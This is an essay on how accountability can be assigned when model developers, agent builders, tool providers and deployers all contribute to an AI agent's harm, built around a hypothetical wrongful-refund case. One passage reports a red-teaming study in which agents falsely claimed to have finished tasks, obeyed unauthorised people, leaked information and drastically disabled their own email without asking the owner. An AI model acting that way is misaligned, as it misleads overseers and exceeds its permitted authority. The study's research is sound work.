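# Accountability forums for AI agents built and run by many parties

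## What accountability means and who stands behind an AI agent

Accountability is a relationship in which a person or organisation has to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question and judge that conduct. The person or organisation may face consequences as a result. Ministers are accountable to parliaments, doctors to disciplinary tribunals, and companies to courts and regulators. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, such as an order database or a payment service, with limited supervision. Several organisations usually contribute to what one agent does. One trains the underlying model, another turns the model into an agent, others run the tools, and another uses the agent in its own business. If the agent causes harm, each organisation can blame the others, and the person harmed may find nobody who has to answer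 for it.

Scholars of public administration knew of this difficulty long before AI agents existed, because government decisions also pass through many offices before they affect anyone. Their terms apply to companies with few changes.

### The definition and its seven elements

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they possessed. Now authorities answer to citizens instead, and the word's meaning has broadened considerably. Mulgan, in *'Accountability': An Ever-Expanding Concept?* (2000), noted that writers had come to use it even for democratic dialogue in which no one calls anyone to account. Mulgan argues that this broader use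 risks weakening the importance of outside scrutiny.

Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to let a researcher establish whether accountability exists in a given case. A relationship qualifies when it has seven elements:

1. an actor and a forum stand in a relationship to each other;
2. the actor has an obligation towards the forum;
3. the obligation is to explain and justify;
4. the subject of the explanation is the actor's own conduct;
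5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

The actor, the party that has to answer, can be an individual or an organisation. The forum it answers to can be a single person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Political scientists often call the actor "the agent" because it acts on behalf of someone else. From here on, "actor" always means a person or an organisation, and "agent" means software.

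The obligation in the second element may be legal, informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. For Bovens, the actor must feel bound to come forward and must not be free to give any account it pleases. The account must also go to a specific forum. A press release about a company's commitment to responsible AI does not qualify, because the company has no obligation to issue it and does not address it to a specific forum.

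The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, how it did it and what effect it had. After a failure, the actor normally also gives reasons and justifications. The forum then questions the actor, and can challenge whether the information is complete or whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and consequences may follow. Strength at one stage does not guarantee strength at the next. Papadopoulos (2023) points out in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* that a detailed account need not lead to a searching debate or a serious penalty, and that a forum with large formal powers can be ineffective if it lacks the will or the capacity to use them.

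Consequences can include more than fines and damages. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. The courts could impose formal penalties, but Bovens also counts the damage that the publicity did to her reputation and career as a consequence. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste, but it usually has to leave enforcement to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

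Other scholars disagree more about details than about this core. In *Public Accountability*, Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014) reviewed the literature across several disciplines and found that about 40 per cent of recent papers used formal definitions compatible with a minimal consensus that accountability means giving answers after the fact, to someone with a legitimate claim to them, with something at stake. They also distinguish accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that makes the organisation answer. Public debate tends to confuse the two, and discussion of AI leans heavily towards the virtue. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, remark that AI policy often treats accountability as a general principle or a quality that systems should have, where a concrete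 legal mechanism would be possible. They illustrate the mechanism with a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. The bank is the actor, and a customer who suspects discriminatory data is the forum. The customer asks the bank to explain how it assessed creditworthiness, and may get the decision revised.

### Five neighbouring ideas

Koppell treats transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness as five dimensions of accountability. Bovens objects that nobody can measure such different things on one scale. The five are easier to handle as separate ideas that can accompany accountability or substitute for it.

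Transparency means information is open to view. It helps a forum but does not create one. If an airline publishes the number of complaints its booking agent receives each month, anyone can read the figure, but publishing it gives no one a right to ask the airline why complaints doubled in March.

Responsiveness means adapting to what people want. A bank that surveys its customers and then adds Polish and Urdu to its chatbot has been responsive, but it has not yet justified anything it did. Bovens distinguishes responsiveness from accountability by timing, since consultation informs a decision before it is made and accountability concerns a decision already made. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, adds that a puppet carrying out someone else's will, with no discretion of its own, is not a proper object of accountability because it made no decision that it could defend.

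Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, alongside orders, financial incentives and regulations that direct conduct in advance. A spending limit in an agent's settings controls the agent effectively, but it is not accountability, because no one explains anything to anyone when the limit blocks a payment.

A person can be morally responsible without being accountable to anyone. An engineer who skipped a test may lie awake judging herself, but if nobody ever asks her about the test, she is not accountable for it. According to Novelli and colleagues, the difference is that accountability involves an external point of view. They also note that under strict liability, where the law imposes a duty to pay without requiring fault, a company may have to answer for an outcome even though it is not morally to blame.

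Liability, the legal duty to pay or make good, is one possible consequence at the end of the accountability process, but it can also arise without that process. A delivery company can settle a claim for a lost parcel within the hour without telling the customer how its routing agent lost the parcel or how many others were lost the same way. That may be enough for this customer, but it is not enough for later customers, whose parcels could be lost for the same reason.

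### The dispute over sanctions

Scholars disagree about whether the seventh element belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require possible sanctions. He argues that the possibility of a penalty, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. He then replaces "sanctions" with the milder "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress very effectively, and because a forum may also reward good conduct.

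Lindberg instead requires that the forum be able to sanction an actor that refuses to inform or to justify. A power to punish the decision itself gives the forum more leverage, but he thinks accountability can exist without it. He too uses the example of the ombudsman, who typically cannot penalise an office for a bad decision but can go to court if the office withholds information. Without a sanction for withholding information, he argues, decision-makers disclose only what they are comfortable disclosing, and so decide for themselves how far they are held to account. Four years later, in *Mapping accountability*, Lindberg (2013) criticised Bovens's definition directly. He argued that the language of actors and forums restates a classic idea in new words, and that Bovens avoids "sanction" only because he wrongly takes the English word to mean punishment alone.

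By contrast, Kun (2025) applies the concept to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and states that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun accepts a sanction either for refusing to respond or for what the forum finds, and argues that both are meant to change the system in ways that protect its users later.

Bovens and Lindberg differ less in practice than the tone suggests. Both would accept an ombudsman as an accountability forum. They disagree about a body that can force a company to produce and explain its records when nothing the records show can have consequences for the company, not even bad publicity. Such a body meets Lindberg's conditions but not Bovens's. Bovens's conditions suit businesses better, because a company that loses nothing by answering truthfully has little commercial reason to repair the fault, particularly if the repair costs money and the harm falls on other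 people's customers. Lindberg's narrower condition, that a forum can penalise a failure to answer, still matters because a forum without that power may never learn enough to judge anything.

### What an AI agent is and who contributes to it

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators, responsible for competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as AI services that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. A chatbot is an agent in this sense if it uses the information it finds to plan and complete a task, for example by checking an order, deciding on a claim and sending the payment, but not if it only looks up a returns policy.

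An agent is built around one or more AI models, often large language models, which are trained to process and generate text. Ordinary software around the model passes data in and out, stores memory of earlier steps and turns the model's output into calls to other services. The agent works in a loop. Given a goal and the current information, the model selects a step, the software executes it through a tool, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. An error in one result can therefore affect every later step. Well-designed agents keep a trace, a time-stamped record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and approvals.

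The DRCF distinguishes three groups of companies behind such a system: model providers, system providers and deployers. It treats payment processors, couriers and other outside services as third parties that the agent connects to. A change in an outside service can alter what the agent does, so it makes sense to count tool providers as a fourth group. The table sets out the usual position of each.

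| Party | What it controls | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains and supplies the model | The model's general behaviour, including its tendency to guess or to stop when information is missing | Text that passes through its own servers, if it hosts the model and keeps records | The deployer's customer files; whether a particular decision was right |
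| Agent builder: turns the model into an agent | Instructions, memory, permissions, connections to tools, checks on incoming data | The agent's design and test results; live traces, if the deployer shares them | How the developer trained the model; changes that a tool provider is planning |
| Tool provider: runs a service the agent calls | The service, its data format and the timing of changes to it | Requests that reach the service and its own replies | What the agent does with a reply |
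| Deployer: puts the agent to work | The task, the business rules, spending limits, human review, and whether to use an agent at all | Customer records, complaints and final outcomes | The model's training; often the builder's code |

Contracts and technical choices shift these boundaries. A developer that releases a model for download cannot see how it is used on other companies' servers, and a large firm may fill two rows of the table by building and deploying its own agent. The affected person, meaning anyone whose interests the agent's actions touch, controls none of the things listed in the table. A customer, for example, typically sees only a chat window and a result.

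### The refund example

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to decide refund claims, and the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 refunds averaging £60, or £120,000 in total.

Four things had to go wrong. The agent got order dates from an outside service, whose operator, the tool provider, changed the date format without notice. The agent builder had not included a check for such a change, so the agent's software failed to read the new dates and passed the orders to the model without them. The model filled in plausible dates instead of stopping or asking for help, and those dates put the claims outside the retailer's refund period. The retailer, as deployer, had earlier removed human review of refunds under £100. All 2,000 claims were under that amount, so no employee reviewed them before the refusals went out.

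Regulators have already considered a similar case. The DRCF's paper describes an imaginary retailer whose assistant initiates refunds within preset limits. It lists a wrongly denied refund among the risks of agents that nobody can easily question, and warns that consumers may find it harder to identify which organisation to contact.

Suppose one of the 2,000 customers goes back and complains to the retailer's chatbot, which is the agent itself. The chatbot apologises, repeats that the order is outside the refund period and gives a wrong date. How many of Bovens's seven elements does this exchange contain?

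The first is only partly present. A customer can be a forum, as in the bank example, and the retailer could be the actor, but no one from the retailer is taking part, and the customer does not know that the other three companies exist. Kun sometimes treats the AI system itself as the party that should answer. The chatbot can generate answers, but it has no money, licence or reputation of its own to lose, and it did not decide to remove human review.

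The second element, obligation, is missing from the conversation, because typing a complaint into the chat window does not oblige any person to come forward and explain. The retailer still has legal duties. The DRCF stresses that UK consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

The third element is missing even though the customer receives a reason for the refusal, because that reason rests on the invented date and so repeats the fault. The fourth is missing because the chatbot's replies concern only the customer's order. They don't cover the conduct that needs justifying, which is an unannounced format change, a missing check, a model that guesses and a decision to do without reviewers.

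Questioning, the fifth, exists only in form. The customer can ask as often as she likes, and might even send a receipt with the right date on it, but her questions reach only software.

On the sixth, the customer can form an opinion, but it binds nobody, and the only party reviewing the refusal is the system that issued it. Lindberg's work points to a further gap, because judgement needs a standard and the only one in the exchange is the retailer's refund policy, which covers just the refusal. The customer has no standard for how much notice a tool provider should give or what a builder should check.

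As for consequences, the customer can shop elsewhere and post an angry review, which is a small, informal consequence for the retailer. The tool provider, the agent builder and the model developer face none. The other 1,999 customers are each having a separate conversation about their own £60, so unless someone at the retailer compares the complaints, it will look as if 2,000 people each missed a deadline.

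A complaint would go better if it reached a manager with access to the trace. She could see that the dates were wrong, pay the refunds and explain to the customer why the retailer had stopped reviewing small claims. She could not explain why the order service changed its format, or why the model guessed, unless the companies concerned had to answer to her in turn.

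## The problem of many hands in chains of AI companies

Each of the four companies behind the refused refunds could truthfully tell a customer that its own mistake would have harmed nobody if any of the other three had done its job. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who answers for an outcome that many people or organisations contributed to. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave the problem its standard analysis in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that government officials can answer for much more than they usually do, provided the people judging them examine their excuses carefully.

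### Thompson's argument

Many officials contribute in different ways to each government decision, so it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming either the person in charge or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means.

The hierarchical response puts responsibility on whoever is at the top. Punishing a leader who could not have prevented the outcome is unfair, but more often the leader suffers few consequences. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) quotes his original article on officials who regularly announce "I accept full responsibility". The announcement reassures the public, makes the official look courageous and often ends the debate before anyone has asked what the other officials did.

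The collective response blames everyone involved, or the organisation as a whole. Either all the members are equally to blame or none of them is, whatever each one did. An official who fought a policy is judged the same as one who pushed it through. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a later book by Thompson, notes that this goes against common moral intuitions, which Thompson defends. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson calls blaming "the system" one of the most common ways officials avoid responsibility, although he accepts that the organisation may be the only feasible defendant in a lawsuit. He does not object to fining organisations, but he thinks individuals must be held responsible too, because they have to carry out any reform and need an incentive to do so.

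Thompson proposes judging each person's own conduct instead. An official is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The causal criterion is easy to meet. Conduct counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson, quoted by Dobel, calls this test "deliberately weak". Many people can meet it at once, and meeting it does not show how much anyone is to blame. Singling out one contributor as an important cause also requires judging what people could expect of her. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but if she neglected her duty, it is fair to call her one of its main causes.

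Officials often answer the causal criterion with the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is often true. Thompson rejects the excuse because every official could use it, which would leave nobody responsible. He therefore amends the criterion so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done something sufficient to bring about the outcome. Suppose two managers each order the same safety alarm switched off. Neither order is necessary, because the other would have been enough, but under the amended test both managers caused the alarm to be off.

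The other criterion, which Thompson calls volitional, is whether the person could have acted differently, and it allows for degrees. Ignorance does not excuse someone who chose not to know or negligently failed to find out. An executive has no such excuse if she should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make drilling teams likely to skip procedures, even if she did not foresee that a particular team would skip a particular one.

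"I had no choice" does not usually excuse an official completely. It tends to mean that the official did not choose which options were available. Thompson borrows an example from Aristotle, a sea captain who has to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for his decision, but anyone judging him has to consider what else he could realistically have done.

A party that is more responsible in this sense does not necessarily owe more money. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004, a reprint of the essay) separates degrees of responsibility from shares of compensation, two things the law tends to link.

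All of this concerns people inside a single organisation. A chain of AI companies has no minister at the top, and a court cannot fine the chain because it is not a legal person, so the hierarchical and collective responses are even less useful here than in government. The two criteria carry over better, because a company can cause an outcome, fail to find something out and have better or worse options. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation is a moral agent, but Thompson points out that fines and condemnation can work whether or not it is one. The criteria do have to be applied first to the companies and then to the people inside any company that was at fault.

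### Describing the outcome more narrowly

It is easier to hold individuals responsible when the outcome they answer for is defined narrowly. In April 2010 an oil rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that there may be no individual who counts as the cause of the environmental harm from a spill on that scale. It is easier to find the people responsible for failing to take the usual safety precautions while drilling the well. The narrower outcome can also be a continuing practice, so managers can answer for how their organisation makes decisions as well as for single decisions.

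The same method works on the refund example. Four companies contributed to 2,000 customers losing £120,000, but only one of them changed a date format without warning.

Thompson admits that this method has a limit. Even after investigators have found every mistake and apportioned the blame, the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of the individual faults. Forgetting to announce a format change and leaving out a check on incoming dates are both ordinary lapses. Most of the harm came from how they combined, and no company had the job of looking for dangerous combinations. Thompson's remedy, which he calls design responsibility, is to give named people that job before the next failure.

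### Four barriers that computers add

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing and identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revises this analysis for machine learning, in which developers train software on data instead of writing out all its rules. It concludes that machine learning has made all four barriers higher.

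Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, and separate groups of engineers write separate modules. Programs also depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well as code. Machine learning adds more stages, from framing the task and choosing the data to training, testing and monitoring the model, and different people may handle each one. Companies also build on models that other companies have trained, so a single component may already be the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm through these stages as a solvable technical problem.

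The second barrier is the belief that all software has bugs, which makes it seem unreasonable to blame anyone for a particular one. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because statistical error is part of how it works. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that they expected errors in 6 per cent of cases. However, that error rate is the result of human decisions. A model developer could similarly defend the invented dates in the refund example by saying that language models sometimes produce false details.

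People also blame the computer itself. A retailer's call-centre worker does this, probably without meaning to mislead anyone, when telling a customer that "the system" refused her claim. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer variant in which the company blames the user, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature.

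Ownership without liability means that software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use their licence terms to deny responsibility for what the products do. Some suppliers now also cite trade secrets when refusing to let independent auditors examine their systems.

Professional expectations can lower these barriers. Many machine-learning researchers came to expect developers to look for unfairness and correct it, which made it harder to excuse discriminatory results as unavoidable errors. Developers' customers could come to expect the same effort to find and correct invented facts.

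### Chains of online services

When Nissenbaum wrote, a software company typically combined its own code with other people's components and sold a finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that much AI no longer reaches its users this way. Companies rent models and other functions over the internet, and each supplier keeps running its own part on computers it controls. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own.

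Chains of AI services change the problem of many hands. A company that sold a finished product could at least examine all of it. In a chain of services, typically no company has overall control, and a fault in one service can spread to every application that relies on it. Companies further along the chain may notice only that something is behaving oddly, and may not be able to tell where the fault began or what they can do about it.

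Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest. Knowing a supplier's name is not enough to assess the risks reliably. Someone would have to know both how the supplier trained the model and how the customer uses it, and often nobody does. The horizon also matters after a failure, because a company that cannot tell who might later demand an account from it may not know which records to keep.

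Unequal bargaining power makes the problem worse. A large AI supplier may have so many customers that it hardly depends on any one, while a small customer may be unable to operate without the supplier. The supplier can therefore set standard terms that disclaim liability and let it change or withdraw the service at will. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of European data protection law, which places the main duties on the "controller" of personal data and lighter ones on a "processor" that follows the controller's instructions. The customer usually counts as the controller, although the supplier decides much of what the service does. The EU's highest court has repeatedly identified controllers by who actually influences the processing rather than by what the contract says, and it accepts that a chain can have several controllers. However, this only helps once someone brings a case or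 opens an investigation.

The paper analyzes how the industry works and does not measure how often a company fails to trace a fault. In the refund example, the horizon is a practical obstacle, since all four companies exist and could compare records if they had a reason to. The obstacle grows when the list of companies is not settled in advance.

### What agents add

Cobbe and colleagues noticed that a chain may differ each time it runs. In their example, when one service detects a face in a video, it passes the image to another service, which identifies the person. In ordinary software, a programmer has written the rule for passing the image on and can explain it. An agent's model can instead choose a tool as it works. If the refund agent had three sources of delivery dates, the builder might have to read the trace to find out which company had supplied the date for an order. The builder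 chose the three options but the model picked one, so no person at any of the companies decided to use that source for that customer.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel has arrived. The reply depends on the courier's own model developer, agent builder and tool providers. The retailer has no contract with any of them and may never learn their names.

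Updates can make it hard to confirm why an agent failed. Cobbe and colleagues note that suppliers regularly update their models, and that customers may be unable to see what has changed or to reassess the risks. In a variation on the refund example, the builder tests the agent in March, the developer updates the model in May, and the wrongful refusals begin in June. The March version stopped when a date was missing, but the updated version fills one in. The builder can produce its successful tests, the developer can show that the new version makes fewer mistakes on average, and both may be telling the truth. If the developer has withdrawn the March version, nobody can run the two side by side to confirm what changed.

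Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks in conditions that raised several of these questions. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, access to a chat service and a memory that lasted between conversations. They could also run commands on their machines without restriction and rewrite their own instruction files. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them fail.

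The paper presents 11 case studies of failures. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, some disclosed sensitive information, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the computer's state showed otherwise. The paper also describes attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

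Responsibility was particularly unclear in one case where an agent was dealing with a conflict over keeping information confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client, without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. The agent's owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, had let it disable its own email but not delete a message. The provider had trained a model that took a drastic step when it should have asked the owner. Anyone who pressed the agent to protect the information also contributed. Thompson's advice to narrow the outcome helps here. The owner can answer for the missing tool, and the provider for the model's tendency to act drastically when it lacks the right means. Neither fault fully explains why the agent lost its email, because that took both faults and a conversation that brought them together.

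The experiment also shows how hard it can be to establish which version of an agent did something. The agents could edit their own instructions as a result of conversations, and the researchers upgraded the agents' software midway through the study, partly because scheduled tasks kept failing.

The 11 cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Many of the researchers were trying to cause trouble, and the agents had wider permissions than a careful business would allow. On the other hand, one research team set up all the agents and kept full logs of the chats. A retailer trying to reconstruct a similar failure would need the cooperation of companies that might prefer not to help.

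### The refund example under Thompson's criteria

All four companies in the refund example pass the causal test, because the wrongful refusals would not have gone out if any one of the four faults had been absent. They differ in how good their excuses are.

| Company | What it did or failed to do | Likely excuse | Strength of the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | Changed the date format without notice | It did not know that anyone used the dates to decide refunds | Weak: it only had to foresee that some customer's software read the dates |
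| Agent builder | Left out a check for dates the software could not read | Nobody warned it about the change | Very weak: format changes are a familiar fault, and the check was within its power |
| Model developer | Supplied a model that filled in missing dates | Any other model would have done the same | Partial: the defence fails on causation, but the developer's options may have been limited |
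| Retailer | Removed human review of refunds under £100 | Reviewing every small claim cost too much | Weak: it had cheaper options than reviewing every claim |

Thompson rejects the kind of excuse the developer offers because everyone could use it. If every developer could point to its competitors' models, none would ever have to answer for a model that invents dates. The developer has a better defense under the volitional criterion, because it could not have known about this retailer's order service and may have had no way to stop the model from ever guessing. But it could have tested how the model behaved when information was missing and told builders what it found. How much the developer is to blame depends on whether it did both.

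The retailer is in a similar position to Aristotle's captain, but an easier one, because it could have reviewed some claims without reviewing them all. If an employee had checked one in every fifty refusals, chosen at random, they would have seen about 40 of the 2,000 wrongful ones.

On these facts, the builder and the retailer are the most responsible, followed by the tool provider and then the developer. The builder and the retailer could each easily have taken a precaution, and both should have expected something like this to go wrong. Other facts could change this order. The tool provider would be more to blame if it had promised its customers 30 days' notice of any change, and the developer would be more to blame if it had advertised a model that asks for missing information. The retailer would bear more of the blame if the builder had warned it in writing to keep human review until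 the agent had better checks. The customer can't see any of these documents, and each company probably has only some of them.

### Whether negligence law already copes

A sceptic could reply that lawyers solved this problem long ago. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, has always had to deal with accidents that have several causes. Courts start from a test of causation much like Thompson's, and a defendant does not escape liability merely because others were careless too. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, discusses Cobbe and colleagues' paper and lists several established models of liability that remain useful. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. Market-share liability divides the damages among manufacturers according to their sales when nobody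 can tell whose product did the harm. The reviewer also mentions product liability and enterprise liability.

The sceptic is right that a court with all four companies' records could probably work out what each had done. The customers may not even need negligence law. The retailer owed them their refunds, so they can claim against it without knowing anything about date formats.

It is harder to hold the other three companies liable. At the second stage of causation in negligence law, a later event can release someone whose carelessness contributed to the harm. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide from a Hong Kong legal information service, the event has to be new, independent and significant enough to break the chain of causation. The tool provider could point to the builder's missing check, and the builder could point to the retailer's decision to remove human review. These defences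 might well fail, since both lapses were foreseeable, but every company except the last can make such an argument.

A claimant also needs evidence, and some of it lies beyond the accountability horizon. The Jotwell reviewer warns that it may be impossible to identify which company or combination of companies caused a given output. That is too pessimistic for the refund example, but it could well be true of an agent that chose its tools as it went and relied on a model its developer has since replaced. Even with good evidence, few people would sue four companies over £60. English courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, such as these, in negligence.

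Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for the companies best placed to prevent harms produced by many hands. They argue that this would shift the burden of bad luck away from victims and encourage those companies to take more care. Strict liability would make claims much easier to prove, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for a court to ask who did what, because the claimant could win without an answer.

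The sceptic's reply is therefore stronger on compensation than on accountability. After the Gulf oil spill, the US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating the victims. Yet Thompson wrote in 2014 that the investigations and legal proceedings had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible for the spill.

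## Which party should be called to answer

A forum that wants an account of the 2,000 refused refunds has to decide which party to question first. It usually learns which company is most to blame only after someone has begun to answer, so it can't simply start there. Bovens describes four strategies that forums use when many hands contributed to an outcome. He had public bodies in mind, so the strategies assume one organisation with members, managers and a head, and each works less well in a chain of separate companies.

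### Four strategies for a forum

The corporate strategy treats the organisation as a single actor. Most Western countries accept that an organisation can be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law, so a court or regulator can hold it to account directly without working out which employee did what. The organisation also outlasts its staff, and Bovens points out that people often leave before it becomes obvious that their ideas worked badly.

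In the refund example, customers and regulators can treat the retailer as one actor and need not know which manager removed human review, but this gives them only the retailer's account. The tool provider, the agent builder and the model developer are separate legal persons, so a forum that wants to hear from them has to call each one separately. The problem of many hands now arises among the companies in the chain instead of among the employees of one company.

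Under the hierarchical strategy, the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything the organisation did. She then questions her subordinates, who question theirs, so a middle manager is a forum for the people below and an actor towards the people above. Most public organisations officially work this way. An outsider needs to identify only one person, who has the authority to get answers from everyone else.

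The retailer's chief executive has that authority over her own staff. She can order the head of customer service to explain why nobody reviewed small claims. She can only ask the builder to explain its missing check, though the contract may oblige it to reply. The builder can question the developer and the tool provider in the same way. Unlike a chain of command, this arrangement depends on bargaining power, which a small builder may lack.

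Under the collective strategy, a forum may make any member of the organisation answer for the whole. Bovens concedes that this quickly resolves the practical difficulties, but he shares Thompson's objection to it. In the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would have treated the director who ordered secret accounts the same as a statistician who only processed data. He thinks the strategy suits small bodies whose members decide together, such as a cabinet.

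The four companies in the refund example never decided anything together. If a customer picked the tool provider, a firm that might earn a few pounds a month from the builder would have to answer for £120,000 of refusals. It could perhaps pay, but it could not explain why the retailer had stopped reviewing small claims, because it would not know. Joint and several liability has the same limitation.

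That leaves the individual strategy, in which each person answers for their own contribution. Bovens, like Thompson, considers it far more morally adequate. His model is medicine, where a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far a particular doctor's work met professional standards. This prevents doctors from shifting their responsibility to the hospital and means its managers don't have to take all the blame.

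For the refund example, such a tribunal would need to find at least four people: whoever changed the date format, the engineer who wrote the software that read it, the person who decided how to test the model, and the retailer's manager. They work for different companies, perhaps in different countries, and no professional body has authority over all of them. They also do not share a written standard like the one a medical tribunal applies. An expert witness could say what a careful engineer does about unreadable dates, but another expert might disagree.

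Bovens observes that the hierarchical and collective strategies face moral objections mainly at the judgement stage, when a forum may impose sanctions. A forum can therefore use different strategies at different stages, making one company answer first because that is quick, but basing the consequences on what each company and person did. Regulators and commentators disagree about which company should answer first.

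### Starting with the deployer

UK regulators start with the deployer. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, the country's main consumer protection regulator, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and might also have to compensate its customers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) also takes the view that an agent's autonomy does not remove an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law, although its paper is not a statement of policy.

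In one of its examples, the CMA says that a business using a refund agent should design it around customers' statutory rights and the business's own terms. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, checking in particular that decisions reflect any differences in time limits and amounts due. If the agent sometimes ignores an extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct its instructions. The retailer in the refund example would do badly against this guidance, because nobody reviewed claims under £100 and the fault concerned the time limits that the CMA wants people to check.

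The best argument for starting with the deployer is that it chose to use an agent for this work. Customers know its name, it holds their money, and it can pay the refunds before anyone finds out why the dates were wrong. A retailer could not justify keeping a customer's £60 by saying that a clerk had misread the order date, and it is hard to see why a misreading by software should be different. A deployer that knows it will have to answer also has a reason to question suppliers before it buys.

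However, the deployer may be unable to repair the fault. The retailer can instruct the agent to stop when a date is missing, but the model may not always follow that instruction, and the retailer can't retrain it. If 500 retailers use agents built on the same model, each might answer for the dates its agent invented and add its own patch, while no forum asks the developer why the model invents dates.

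Pressure to answer can also fall on a person with very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe that workers whom customers never see can also be exposed to liability. These data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short-term contracts correct the errors of systems that companies market as autonomous.

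A moral crumple zone would be easy to create in the refund example. Suppose the retailer had kept one reviewer and given her 400 refusals to approve in each eight-hour day. She would have 72 seconds for each, and her screen would show the invented date next to the refund policy, so every refusal would look correct. After five days, the retailer could produce her approval for all 2,000 and tell a regulator that a human had checked every decision.

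The CMA's guidance asks for a human "actively checking" the agent's decisions. It does not require a pointless check, but a business could read it that way. According to the DRCF, the UK's data protection regulator wants the people involved in significant decisions to be genuinely able to oversee and intervene. The DRCF also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people tire of an agent's requests for permission and begin to approve them automatically. The reviewer would need access to the original order records, enough time to look at them and the authority to stop the agent. If she had all three and still approved the refusals, it would be fair to question her.

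A small company can be in much the same position as the reviewer. A corner shop that rents a finished refund agent, with no settings to change and no access to the trace, can do little except switch it off. The retailer in the refund example has less reason to complain, because it chose the £100 threshold itself. The shop should still answer first, because excusing it would leave its customers with nobody to ask, but it needs a way to pass their questions to its suppliers and get replies.

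### Starting with the developer

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected arguments for both sides in a report on AI accountability. According to its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), developers make critical early decisions about a model and know things about it that nobody else knows, so they may be in the best position to manage certain risks. Some commenters added that certain models should not go into use before an independent evaluation.

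The case for calling the developer is strongest when many deployers share a fault. Only the developer can change the model, and one change could protect the customers of all 500 retailers. *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026 by the FCA, the UK's financial services regulator, examines how AI may change retail finance. It describes the danger of many firms relying on the same model provider, because an outage, a security breach or a decline in the model's quality could affect all of them at once. Finding such a fault by questioning the firms one at a time would be slow.

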